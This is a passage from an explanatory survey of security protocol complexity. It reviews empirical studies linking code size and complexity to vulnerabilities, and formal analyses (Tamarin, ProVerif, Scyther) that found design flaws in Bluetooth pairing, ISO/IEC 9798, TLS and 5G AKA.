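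To choose a variant, the devices first tell each other what they support. An attacker can alter those messages and make each device run a different variant. Claverie and colleagues therefore tested every pairing of variants within each technology, which gives 13² + 11² + 8² = 354 cases. Tamarin normally assumes perfect cryptography, so they added known weaknesses, such as numbers short enough to guess by trying them all. They found five new attacks, four of which confuse a Legacy mode with a Secure one.

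In two of these four, clearer on-screen instructions can protect users, because the two modes ask them to do different things. In the other two, both modes ask the user to read a short number from one device and type it into the other. The Legacy protocol leaks the number, and the attacker uses it to complete Secure pairing with the other device. Secure pairing assumes that nobody else knows the number, but the user has unknowingly given it to a weaker protocol. Both attacks worked on ordinary Android phones.

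Some earlier formal studies had missed these attacks because they left out the Legacy modes. Ferguson and Schneier had warned that checking every pair of options would become a huge task, but the automated analysis in this study took less than 77 hours of processor time. The human work was greater, since the models run to about 32,000 lines and one configuration alone produced 659 attack traces that the researchers had to sort by hand.

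The two attacks also need a broken Legacy protocol and a number that both modes accept, so the count of modes alone doesn't explain them. Claverie and colleagues see removing Legacy pairing as the only definitive technical fix, but this would cut off devices that support nothing newer. Until Legacy pairing is removed, a device that accepts only Secure pairing is still exposed if its partner accepts Legacy.

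## What measurements say about complexity and vulnerabilities (2008–2026)

To learn whether complex systems fail more often than simple ones, researchers have to count failures across many systems or many parts of one system, because individual cases like the Bluetooth attacks can't show this. Since 2008 several groups have compared measures of complexity with the number of known vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Almost all measured code rather than protocol designs, partly because large software projects publish lists of the vulnerabilities they have fixed.

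### Correlation, precision and recall

Suppose a program has five files.

| File | Lines (rank) | Vulnerabilities (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1) | 1 (2) | −1 |
| B | 200 (2) | 3 (4) | −2 |
| C | 300 (3) | 2 (3) | 0 |
| D | 400 (4) | 0 (1) | 3 |
| E | 500 (5) | 4 (5) | 0 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n items without ties, the formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n²−1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 1 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

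A security reviewer would rather know which files to read. Suppose the reviewer predicts that every file of at least 300 lines is vulnerable. This rule flags C, D and E, and two of those three are vulnerable, so its precision is 2/3. It catches two of the four vulnerable files, so its recall is 1/2. Flagging every file would raise recall to 1, but the reviewer would then have to read every file.

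In real software, unlike in this example, most files have no known vulnerability and all tie for last place. These ties limit how high the correlation can be. If a fraction p of the files is vulnerable, even a measure that ranked every vulnerable file above every other file would reach only about √(3p(1−p)), which is 0.38 when 5% of files are vulnerable and 0.17 when 1% are. A correlation of 0.3 may therefore reflect either a weak relationship or a fairly strong relationship with something rare. Precision and recall help distinguish the two.

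### Firefox, Windows and Linux

*Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?* (Shin and Williams, 2008) compared nine measures of complexity with the known vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript engine, the part of the Firefox browser that runs the programs in web pages. The best correlation was 0.30, according to *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011). Models built on these measures classified over 90% of functions correctly but missed more than 79% of the vulnerable ones. High accuracy is easy to reach when vulnerable code is rare. In the two projects that Shin and colleagues later studied, a model that labeled every file safe would have been correct for 98.6% of them.

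Microsoft's Windows Vista gave researchers a much larger system, with over 40 million lines of code and 66 publicly listed vulnerabilities by April 2009. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010), took measurements of each binary, meaning each compiled program or library, and correlated them with the number of vulnerabilities in it. These are some of the results:

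| Measure of a binary | Rank correlation with vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits | 0.292 |
| Total lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total number of independent paths | 0.276 |
| Engineers who worked on it and then left | 0.270 |
| Highest path count in any one part | 0.207 |
| Amount of code that tests exercised | 0.157 |

Zimmermann and colleagues call all these effects small, but without accounting for the ceiling. Complexity predicts vulnerabilities slightly less well than the number of edits and about as well as the number of departed engineers. These associations don't establish causation. In the last row, for example, more thoroughly tested binaries had more vulnerabilities, probably because Microsoft tested its riskiest components hardest.

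To test how well the measures predicted vulnerabilities, they fitted a statistical model to a random two-thirds of the binaries, applied it to the remaining third, and repeated this 100 times. With some groups of measures, the median precision reached 0.667, so two out of three flagged binaries were vulnerable. Recall was poor even for the model that combined all the measures. Its median recall was about 0.2, so it missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries.

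Zimmermann and colleagues found more of the vulnerable binaries, with somewhat lower precision, when they instead gave a model the list of other components that each binary used. Programs that access the internet tend to depend on the same components, and they face similar attacks. This suggests that what a program does is a better guide to its vulnerabilities than how complicated it is.

Shin and colleagues studied Firefox, which had over two million lines of code, and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, which had over three million lines and 258 known vulnerabilities. They used 28 measures of complexity, code churn (how often and how heavily developers changed a file) and developer activity (who worked on a file, and with whom). They decided in advance that a model had to find at least 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging less than 25% of the others.

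Models that used only complexity gave the weakest predictions. They met the target in more than half of the 80 tests on Firefox, but in none of the 100 tests on Linux. Models based on churn or on developer activity met it more than half the time on both.

Most of the 28 measures differed between vulnerable and other files in the predicted direction. But many complex files have no known vulnerability, and because these far outnumber the vulnerable files, precision was below 5% in every model. For one Firefox release of about 11,000 files, the combined model flagged 2,640 for inspection, which would take one engineer over seven years at one working day per file.

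### Length or complexity

These measures of complexity are hard to separate from size. A binary's total path count is a sum over all its functions, so it rises as the binary gets longer, and in Vista it correlated with vulnerabilities almost exactly as well as the line count did. In Firefox, the complexity models identified vulnerable files mostly by flagging long ones. They flagged between 22% and 34% of the files, but those files contained 74% to 85% of the code. To find the same number of vulnerabilities, a reviewer who followed the models would have read at best 7% fewer lines than one who picked files at random, and at worst 3% more.

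El Emam and colleagues had described this problem in 2001, in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*. They studied ordinary faults in a large telecommunications system written in C++, whose code is organised into units called classes. Several measures of class design appeared to predict faults, but none did once they controlled for class size.

Controlling for size is the right way to test whether tangled code is worse than plain code of the same length. But a designer deciding whether to add a feature also needs to consider the effect of size itself. If the feature needs 5,000 lines and flaws grow in proportion to lines, adding it makes the system less secure even if the code is no more tangled than before. Size alone could therefore justify building less, though it gives no guidance on how to structure what is built.

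Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in language models. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), they trained a simple classifier on code measures alone, and it detected vulnerable code about as well as the best language models they tested. When they changed a measure's value, the language models' predictions tended to shift with it. Those models seem to have relied partly on how complicated the code looked, though this may not be true of the much stronger models released since.

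### Four releases of OpenSSL

None of these projects is mainly about cryptography. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021), the study people now cite for security protocols, is a preprint that covers 312 vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries. Such libraries contain ready-made code for encryption and for protocols such as TLS. The best known, OpenSSL, became famous in April 2014 for Heartbleed, a missing length check that let attackers read a server's private memory.

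Different projects report vulnerabilities in different ways, so Blessing and colleagues compared OpenSSL releases with each other. For each of four major releases, they estimated the net lines added since the previous one and counted the vulnerabilities it introduced. Ranks in this table run from smallest to largest.

| Release | Lines added (rank) | Vulnerabilities introduced (rank) | Average path complexity |
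|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 (2010) | 15,510 (1) | 12 (1) | 6.7 |
| 1.0.1 (2012) | 18,766 (2) | 33 (4) | 6.7 |
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 22,236 (3) | 25 (2) | 6.9 |
| 0.9.8 (2005) | 23,174 (4) | 28 (3) | 6.8 |

The preprint gives a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines and vulnerabilities and calls this "a strong linear relationship". The standard formula gives 0.4. The differences in rank are 0, −2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60. A value of 0.8 would require the two orderings to match except for one swap of neighbours, but release 1.0.1 is two places out. Rank correlation also doesn't test whether a relationship is linear. The usual measure for that is the Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks and gives 0.61.

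With only four releases, it hardly matters which figure is right. Four items can come in 24 orders, of which nine give a correlation of 0.4 or more and four give 0.8 or more. So even if lines and vulnerabilities were unrelated, a correlation at least as high as the printed 0.8 would occur by chance one time in six.

Blessing and colleagues treat 1.0.1, the release that introduced Heartbleed, as an outlier. They suggest that the publicity around Heartbleed led people to find more of the release's other flaws. Without it, the remaining three releases fall in the same order on both measures, but three items would do so by chance one time in six.

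The table is about how much code each release added. Complexity in the narrower sense, the average number of independent paths through the code, barely changed between releases, so it can't explain why one release introduced 12 vulnerabilities and another 33. Its rank correlation with the vulnerability counts, adjusted for the tie, is about −0.1.

The same preprint's comparison between systems gives more support to the complexity thesis. The rates are per line added, so system size alone doesn't explain the differences.

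| System | Average path complexity | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6.5 | 1.19 |
| Mozilla NSS (cryptographic library) | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux (operating system) | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Wireshark (network analysis tool) | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Blessing and colleagues, who don't calculate this correlation, use the figures to argue that cryptographic code produces vulnerabilities at up to three times the rate of other code. But that gap comes almost entirely from OpenSSL, since NSS's rate is only about 12% above Ubuntu's. The columns also cover different periods. The path figures are averages over each system's five latest major versions, while the vulnerability rates come from releases between about 2010 and 2015. OpenSSL may rank first because of its complexity, the unusual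 attention it received, or both.

Most of the vulnerabilities in the preprint had little to do with protocol design. Only 27% were cryptographic errors of any kind, while 37% were memory-handling errors, such as reading past the end of a stored message. Memory-handling errors are implementation flaws, and some programming languages largely prevent them.

*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, reports "a correlation" between complexity and insecurity in its abstract, where the preprint's abstract had "a strong correlation". The newer abstract attributes 48.4% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries at least partly to memory errors. It adds that over a third of all the vulnerabilities were in code that implements TLS or its predecessor SSL. Protocol code is thus a large source of vulnerabilities, but this count doesn't separate mistakes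 in the code from mistakes in the protocol.

### Two libraries that deleted code

Heartbleed also led to something closer to an experiment when two groups copied OpenSSL's code in 2014 and started deleting parts of it. The team behind the OpenBSD operating system made LibreSSL, a general replacement for OpenSSL, and removed old ciphers and support for unusual computers. Google made BoringSSL for its own use and removed whatever its Chromium browser and Android didn't need.

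Blessing and colleagues then looked at 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL at the time of the split but became known only after both new libraries had been released. They checked each library's code and records to see which of the 59 did not affect it.

| Library | Share of OpenSSL's code removed | Vulnerabilities escaped |
|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) |

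This is better evidence than the four releases, because all the code had the same origin and everyone was looking for the same 59 flaws. It supports the modest causal claim that deleting code removes the flaws in it.

Blessing and colleagues go further and describe a linear correspondence between code removed and vulnerabilities removed. LibreSSL fits this well. If flaws were spread evenly through the code, it would have avoided 13 vulnerabilities, which is close to the actual number. BoringSSL would have avoided 41, but it avoided only 24. The roughly 180,000 lines that Google deleted contained 0.13 of these vulnerabilities per thousand lines, while the about 89,000 lines it kept contained 0.39, three times the density.

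This has at least two possible explanations. The code that everyone needs, such as the part that runs TLS, may be harder to write correctly than an old cipher. Or researchers may have searched it more thoroughly because more people depend on it, in which case the deleted code contained flaws that nobody has found. The share of code removed was a poor guide to the share of known flaws removed.

The comparison also counts only inherited flaws, not any that the two teams introduced while rewriting the code they kept. Both libraries grew steadily after 2014, and by the time of the preprint LibreSSL was about as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

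### How hard people looked

The US government's National Vulnerability Database made the two new, smaller libraries look almost free of flaws. From 2010 to 2020, it listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. But Blessing and colleagues found that 44 of the 59 inherited vulnerabilities were still in LibreSSL at its release and 35 were still in BoringSSL.

The attention a project gets can change without any change in its software. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) compared OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed. Before it, the project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterwards it had funding for four full-time developers, and it also had a code audit and a written security policy. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110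 in the five years after it.

During the same period, the project significantly reduced the complexity of its code, and by the end of 2016 it had fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A chart of complexity against reported vulnerabilities over those years would make simpler code appear less secure. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security, since a low number may only mean that nobody is looking for them.

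Walden's figures for individual releases illustrate this. They include every vulnerability that affected a release, even inherited ones, and give the release's size in program statements.

| Release | Updates issued | Statements | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.6 | 2000–2004 | 47,025 | 10 |
| 0.9.7 | 2002–2007 | 60,442 | 9 |
| 0.9.8 | 2005–2015 | 73,837 | 103 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010–2015 | 91,765 | 92 |
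| 1.0.1 | 2012–2016 | 100,415 | 127 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015–2019 | 107,862 | 94 |
| 1.1.0 | 2016–2019 | 100,957 | 30 |
| 1.1.1 | from 2018 | 116,486 | 8 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 84, so the correlation between size and vulnerabilities is 1 − 504/504 = 0. The dates explain the counts much better than size does. All four releases with more than 90 vulnerabilities were receiving updates in 2015, when the search for vulnerabilities was most intense. The two oldest had been retired years earlier. The largest release has the fewest vulnerabilities, but it had been out for little more than a year when Walden collected the data. In Blessing and colleagues' sample, the median vulnerability stayed exploitable for over four years before a fix came out, so a release that young will always have a low count.

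Timing may not be the whole explanation, because 1.1.0 was also the first major release after the clean-up and may be better code. If so, the improvement didn't fully last. PyCA, which maintains a widely used Python cryptography package, praises the work that followed Heartbleed but says that OpenSSL 3, released in 2021, was significantly more complex.

### From code to standards

In the summer of 2026, during a debate about new cryptographic standards, the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) turned the preprint's figures into a forecasting rule in a message to a standards mailing list. Under this rule, a new algorithm would bring one vulnerability for every 1,000 lines of code it is expected to add to cryptographic libraries, and one in eight of those vulnerabilities would be severe. An algorithm that needs 8,000 lines would therefore bring eight vulnerabilities, one of them severe.

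The rule is specific enough to test, unlike most claims about complexity, but its first step uses a rate from OpenSSL alone. The four releases range from 0.77 to 1.76 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and using the rate for NSS would cut the forecast by more than half. The first step also counts flaws of every type, while the second uses the share of "cryptographic" flaws that are severe. By the preprint's own counts, at least a fifth of flaws across all types are severe.

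Bernstein presents the rule as a starting point and adds that refined models account for more than the volume of code. One exception in the message is systems that combine an established algorithm with a new, quantum-resistant one as defence in depth. These need a separate analysis because the rule counts the flaws expected from the second algorithm's code, but not the protection that algorithm is meant to provide if the first one fails.

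A few days later, Gutmann (2026) quoted the preprint's "strong correlation" in *Complexity vs. security*, a post on another cryptography mailing list, to argue against steadily adding to internet standards. Gutmann proposed that working groups remove something every time they add something. Neuhaus (2026) liked the proposal but warned in reply that vulnerabilities are hard to measure. Neuhaus had earlier studied how often projects such as the Apache web server fixed vulnerabilities and found no trend over time. Neuhaus recommended that anyone planning to count vulnerabilities first read a 2013 critique of such statistics by Christey and Martin, who had both run vulnerability databases.

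There is also a gap between the preprint's evidence and Gutmann's argument, because Blessing and colleagues measured code and Gutmann was writing about standards. A new option in a standard usually leads to new code in every library that supports it, and that code will have some flaws. Frequent changes also leave programmers less time to get each version right. Both are reasonable arguments for restraint, but they concern implementation flaws and don't show that protocols with more options are more likely to have flawed designs.

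Studies of specifications come closer to that question. AODV is a standard for finding routes through wireless networks without fixed infrastructure. It states that routes never form loops, in which a packet circles without ever arriving. In *Sequence Numbers Do Not Guarantee Loop Freedom* (2013), van Glabbeek, Höfner and colleagues showed that whether this holds depends on how a programmer resolves ambiguities in the text. They counted 5,184 possible readings. Ten ambiguous passages could produce that many, because the numbers of readings multiply when the ambiguities are independent. For example, six passages with two readings each and four with three would give 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 5,184.

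AODV is an example of harm from an unclear specification, which is only one part of design complexity. Its routing loops can form without an attacker, so they are a failure of correctness more than of security. The gaps Meadows found in the IKE specification carried a similar risk.

Researchers have studied design complexity more directly in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which helps secure internet routing. It lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce a route to them, so that other networks can reject false announcements. Its designers built it from existing general-purpose parts, including a certificate format with many features that routing doesn't need. *Pruning the Tree* (Schulmann and Vogel, 2025) traces much of the system's complexity to this reuse and proposes a leaner design with the same security guarantees.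 The paper reports that this design would eliminate classes of flaws behind at least ten vulnerabilities in existing RPKI software.

A complex design could plausibly lead to insecure code in this way, because an unnecessary format needs a program to read it, and that program has bugs. However, Schulmann and Vogel chose the simplifications knowing which vulnerabilities had already occurred. The simpler design has not faced years of attack, so nobody knows which flaws it would have instead. The ten vulnerabilities were also in the software, not in the protocol's logic.

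None of these studies ranks a set of protocol designs by complexity and then counts their design flaws. Such a study would need to examine every protocol with the same tool under the same assumptions, which removes differences in how hard people looked for flaws. Cremers's 2006 test of 30 published protocols did this, but it tested them in combination, and 30 is a small sample. If the true correlation between design complexity and flaws were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 protocols to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also need a stated security goal for each protocol, which many standards don't provide.

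## Formal analysis of draft and published standards (2010–2018)

In the 2010s, researchers wrote down precise security goals for standards from three bodies, covering general-purpose logins, web encryption and mobile phones. They checked for violations, in most cases with automatic provers, and found design flaws in all three.

### How Tamarin and ProVerif work

Lowe's FDR analysis covered one small system, and extending it to larger ones took a proof by hand. *Formal Verification of Security Protocols* (Delaune, 2026) lists ProVerif (2001) and Tamarin (2013) as the two main tools that handle any number of runs. Both use the symbolic attacker model.

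A Tamarin user describes each role as a set of rules. Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, give an example in which A sends B a message m with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that nobody can compute without a shared key k. In slightly simplified notation, B's role is one rule:

Key(k), In(m, MAC(k : m)) —( Received(m) )→ nothing

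The left side lists what the rule needs, which is a key and an incoming message with the right code. A message with the wrong code doesn't fit the pattern, so the rule can't apply to it. The label in the middle records an event, and the right side lists what the rule produces, here nothing. A's rule has the label Sent(m) and puts m and its code on the network, which the attacker controls.

The user then writes the goal as a logical statement about the labels:

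For all m and i: if Received(m) happens at time i, then Sent(m) happened at some time j < i.

Tamarin searches for a counterexample by assuming that B accepted an m that A never sent, then working backwards through the possible sources of the code. If A computed the code, A sent m. If the attacker computed it, the attacker must have known k, but no rule reveals k. Both cases end in a contradiction, which proves that B accepts m only if A sent it.

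A stricter goal would require A to send m once for every time B accepts it. This goal fails, and Tamarin would return an attack trace in which A sends m once and the attacker delivers it twice. If m is an order to pay £100, the difference matters a great deal. Lowe distinguished four meanings of "authentication", from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What A can conclude about B |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | B has run the protocol at some point |
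| Weak agreement | B has run it with A |
| Non-injective agreement | B has run it with A, and both have the same data |
| Injective agreement | In addition, each of A's runs matches a separate run of B's, which rules out replays |

Tamarin's search may also never end, because the general problem is undecidable. To help it finish, the user can supply lemmas (intermediate statements for Tamarin to prove first) or a small program that guides the search.

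ProVerif translates a protocol into statements of the form "if the attacker knows these messages, the attacker can learn that one". It combines these statements until it derives that the attacker can learn the secret or can draw no new conclusions. The statements don't record how often each step happened, so ProVerif may combine steps in a way that no real run allows. If it finds no derivation of the secret, its proof of secrecy is sound. If it finds one, it tries to reconstruct a real attack from it. When that fails, ProVerif may report "cannot be proved". Delaune notes that this abstraction long made ProVerif weak on protocols that keep counters.

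### Logins that ISO had revised for years

ISO/IEC 9798 is an international standard for entity authentication, or checking who is at the other end of a connection. Other standards require it, including European rules for bank smart cards. Its first four parts contain 17 protocols of one to five messages, each about as small as the 1978 protocol that Lowe broke.

CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's committee for evaluating cryptography, asked researchers to examine the standard. A slide in *Security Protocols Model Checking Standards* (Basin, 2019) reads "Confirmation expected", because ISO had been improving the standard since 1994 and others had already analysed it. One earlier study had found ambiguities in how a receiver splits a message into fields, and ISO had issued corrections. Another had used FDR to find weaknesses in six of the protocols, but had proposed no repairs.

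Basin, Cremers and Meier (2012), in *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, modelled all 17 protocols in Scyther, a forerunner of Tamarin. The modelling took about two weeks. They list attacks on six of the protocols, some new and some that earlier researchers had reported and ISO had not fixed. One of the six is a two-message login in which Ta and Tb are timestamps or counters:

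(1) A → B : Ta, MAC(K : Ta, B)

(2) B → A : Tb, MAC(K : Tb, A)

Both messages have the same form, a number and the receiver's name. An attacker can therefore take B's reply and deliver it to A as the opening message of another session. A then believes B is starting a conversation, when B was only answering one. B is present, so the weakest kind of authentication still holds, but A is wrong about B's role. If the messages carry optional text, A may also mistake its purpose.

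A four-message protocol, in which a trusted server gives two users a shared key, failed more seriously. Suppose Pete, the server, also wants to talk to Bob as an ordinary user and picks Alice as the server. An attacker diverts Pete's request back to Pete, who takes it for a request from Alice and issues a key for Alice and Bob. Half of Pete's reply is encrypted under the key that Pete and Alice share. They use that key in both directions, so Pete, as a user, accepts the reply as Alice's. Pete forwards the other half to Bob. It contains Alice's name, so Bob concludes that Alice is taking part, although she has sent nothing.

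The standard did not forbid a server from playing a second role, nor did it define authentication or describe an attacker. It listed replay and reflection attacks as relevant without claiming that the protocols resisted them, so readers had no precise claim to check. The designers had followed good practice by including one party's name to show which way a message was going, but this method works between two parties and not among three. The FDR study had reported no attack on the server protocols because, according to Basin and colleagues, it left out cases where a party mistakes one kind of data for another.

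The repair adds a tag to every encrypted or authenticated component, identifying the protocol and the component's position in it. It also requires senders to mark optional fields as empty instead of dropping them, and forbids a trusted server from playing another role. Basin and colleagues proved that the repaired protocols achieve non-injective agreement, even when all of them run at once with the same keys, provided that one-way and two-way keys are separate. One program generated the proofs in under 20 seconds, and Isabelle, a general-purpose proof checker, verified them in under three hours. ISO then released a new version of the standard.

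It is unclear how much harm the old version did. Basin and colleagues think most implementations needed only weak authentication, which most of the protocols did provide.

### TLS features that failed in combination

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys. The server usually also presents a certificate, a signed statement linking its name to its public key. Older versions of TLS had two features for repeat handshakes. Resumption let a client and server reuse the master secret from an earlier session and skip the certificates. Renegotiation let them run a new handshake inside an existing connection, for example when a user opened a page that required a client certificate.

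Renegotiation had already needed one repair because an attacker could pass off a client's first handshake as a continuation of the attacker's own connection. The repair made each new handshake include check values from the previous one. It relied on those values belonging to a single connection.

*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that the assumption was false. In the attack, a client connects to a malicious server, which opens its own connection to an honest one. TLS computed the master secret from a shared secret and two nonces but left out the certificate, so with some key exchange methods the malicious server could give both connections the same master secret. The check values still differed because the two handshakes contained different certificates. But if the client resumed the session, the shorter handshake contained no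 certificates, and the check values matched as well. When the client then presented its own certificate in a renegotiation, the honest server attributed the attacker's connection to that client.

Researchers had proved many theorems about TLS, but *Triple Handshake* (Bhargavan, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2015) describes these as "mostly for small simplified models of TLS". The triple handshake attack needs a full handshake, a resumption and a renegotiation in sequence. Once researchers modelled both resumption and renegotiation in ProVerif, the tool reconstructed the attack automatically.

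In ImperialViolet's *TLS Triple Handshakes* (2014), the engineer Adam Langley located the fault in the handshake itself, which "hashes in too little information, and always has". *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) repairs this by making the master secret depend on a hash, or short fingerprint, of the handshake, including the server's certificate.

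Combining modes also produced implementation flaws. Separate documents specified many of TLS's modes, and no standard described the combined state machine, the set of message orders that a program should accept. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with two made-up modes. In one, a client expects message A and then B, and in the other, C and then D. A programmer reusing code may write a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. That client also accepts A followed by D, which neither mode allows.

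Beurdouche and colleagues looked for such errors by generating message sequences that skipped, repeated or swapped steps, and sending them to eight versions of seven common libraries. A correct library should reject every one. They found several serious vulnerabilities that had been in the libraries for years. In one, called FREAK, a client that had chosen strong encryption still accepted a message from an obsolete mode that used deliberately weak keys to comply with old US export rules.

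The results don't support the idea that the library with the most options does worst. OpenSSL had the most complex state machines of the libraries tested, but the newer of its two versions gave suspicious responses to only 3 of the 83 sequences for clients. Mono, which supported just one of the two key exchanges in the tests, gave them to 32 of 35, and CyaSSL, a library for small devices, to 19 of 41. A suspicious response isn't always exploitable, and the tests left out many of OpenSSL's features, so the results compare how carefully programmers handled a common core of features. The vendors patched the flaws, and Beurdouche and colleagues wrote a replacement state machine for OpenSSL with a machine-checked proof that it accepts messages only in the right orders.

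### Analysing TLS 1.3 before deployment

The IETF mostly reacted to attacks on earlier versions of TLS. *An analysis of the transport layer security protocol*, a thesis by Thyla van der Merwe, contrasts this with the "analysis-prior-to-deployment" approach to TLS 1.3. The working group published successive drafts and asked academics to analyse them formally (Blanchet, *TLS 1.3 Verification*, 2017).

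TLS 1.3 removed many features of earlier versions. IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), the current specification, lists the removal of legacy ciphers and two older key exchange methods. Packt's *Major differences between TLS versions 1.3 and 1.2* also lists compression and custom parameters for the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and Codefinity, an online course provider, includes renegotiation. Codefinity also says the number of cipher suites, the named packages of algorithms, fell from over 300 to five. That overstates the simplification, because older cipher suites also specified the key exchange and authentication methods, which TLS 1.3 negotiates separately.

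TLS 1.3 also added features. A client that has connected before can send data in its first message, which saves a round trip but, according to the specification, gives up some security properties. Session resumption now uses pre-shared keys, with or without a fresh key exchange. Blanchet lists security and efficiency as the two reasons for the redesign and calls them potentially contradictory.

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled revision 10 of the draft, including its new modes, in Tamarin. They proved that it met its goals both when only the server authenticated and when both sides did. Tamarin could not find the proofs automatically, so they inspected partial proofs and supplied lemmas by hand.

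They then added a feature that the working group was planning, which let a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake, and Tamarin found an attack. The client authenticated by signing a hash of the handshake messages, which the design assumed was unique to each connection. In a resumed session, however, a malicious server could copy the nonces from one connection to another, giving both the same hash. The client's signature for the malicious server was then also valid at an honest one.

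The hash left out the handshake's last messages, called Finished, which depend on the connection's keys and would have differed between connections. Someone had already suggested including them, but the working group didn't know that the protocol's security depended on it. Revision 11 included them, so the flaw never reached the finished standard.

Cremers and colleagues compare their attack to the triple handshake attack. In both attacks, a value meant to identify a connection left out something that distinguished that connection from another. The same mistake returned with a new feature even though renegotiation had been removed.

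Extensions to TLS have continued since then, and formal analysis has not always kept up. In January 2024, one proposed change had gone through its final review before participants objected that nobody had analysed it formally. In *Proposal*, a message to the working group's mailing list, Deirdre (2024) suggested a panel of experts to decide which changes need analysis, and the group set one up. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2024-tls-02* (2024), the panel is meant to preserve properties that researchers have already proved, and its opinion informs the final review but does not block the group from taking up a draft. A later proposal to the IETF, *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), asks anyone who writes a non-trivial extension to state a threat model and informal security goals, which suggests that some still don't.

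### Missing goals in the 5G login

When a phone joins a mobile network, the network has to identify the subscriber to bill, and the phone has to verify that the network is genuine. 5G AKA is one of two protocols for this in the fifth-generation standard, which the industry group 3GPP finalised in June 2018. It involves the phone, the subscriber's carrier (the home network), and the network the phone connects through (the serving network), which may be run by a foreign company. The phone's SIM card and the home network share a key.

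1. The phone sends its identity, encrypted so that only the home network can read it.
2. The home network sends the serving network a random challenge, a session key and a way to check the phone's answer.
3. The phone checks that the challenge is genuine and new, computes the same session key, and answers.
4. The home network confirms the answer and tells the serving network the subscriber's permanent identity.

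Earlier reviews had covered simpler protocols than the ones in use. 3GPP had checked the third-generation version with an extended form of the BAN logic, assuming that the phone's and the home network's counters always stayed synchronised. Later ProVerif studies replaced the counters with nonces and merged the home and serving networks into one party. Basin, Radomirović and colleagues included the counters, the procedure for resynchronising them and all three parties. They had to extract the rules and goals from 722 pages in four documents.

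The resulting model has about 500 lines, and a party can be in any of 14 states. The researchers spent several person-months writing a program to guide Tamarin's search, and Tamarin then took about five hours to settle 124 lemmas. For each goal, the researchers looked for the weakest set of assumptions under which it holds.

"A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication" (2018) identifies important security goals missing from the standard. The standard never requires the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although establishing that key is a main purpose of the protocol. It does require the home network to learn that the phone is connected to a particular serving network, but a connection at any time in the past would satisfy the wording.

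The protocol also fails some goals, including stated ones, unless the channel between the networks matches each reply with its request. The standard requires that channel to be secret, authentic and safe from replays, but doesn't require this matching. The session key arrives in step 2 and the subscriber's identity in step 4, so if the same two networks are handling two logins at once, nothing in the protocol ties an identity to the right key. An attacker might then be able to have someone else billed.

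This flaw was only a few months old. Version 0.7.1 of the draft sent the identity with the challenge, and version 0.8.0 moved it to the end in March 2018. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, the change was meant to stop dishonest serving networks from learning the identities of subscribers who weren't present. It helped privacy but removed a link that billing relied on. One repair is to return the encrypted identity from step 1 alongside the permanent one in step 4, and another is to state the missing assumption in the standard. Basin and colleagues expect networks to need matched replies anyway for reliability, so many real systems may never have been exposed.

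Another weakness is that the phone can be sure which network is serving it only after both have used the session key. The standard leaves that step to whatever procedure comes next and does not tell the phone to wait for it. Adding the serving network's name to the authenticated part of the challenge would fix this without an extra message. Lowe's 1995 repair also added a name.

The last problem is that an active attacker can track a phone. A phone that rejects a challenge sends one of two errors, depending on whether the challenge was forged or old, and the attacker can use the difference to recognise a particular phone. Researchers had described a version of this attack for 3G, but the 5G standard aimed to protect privacy only against eavesdroppers. The error for old challenges exists because the protocol uses counters, and it uses counters because old SIM cards couldn't generate random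 numbers. According to Basin's slides, a fix would require a major redesign.

The attacks are more certain than the proofs, because anyone can follow an attack trace step by step. 5G AKA hides its counter with exclusive-or, an operation Tamarin had only just begun to support. Delaune reports that researchers have since found a soundness problem in an optimisation for exclusive-or and revised the procedure. Delaune doesn't link the problem to the 5G results, but unlike the ISO proofs, the 5G proofs were not checked by a second program.

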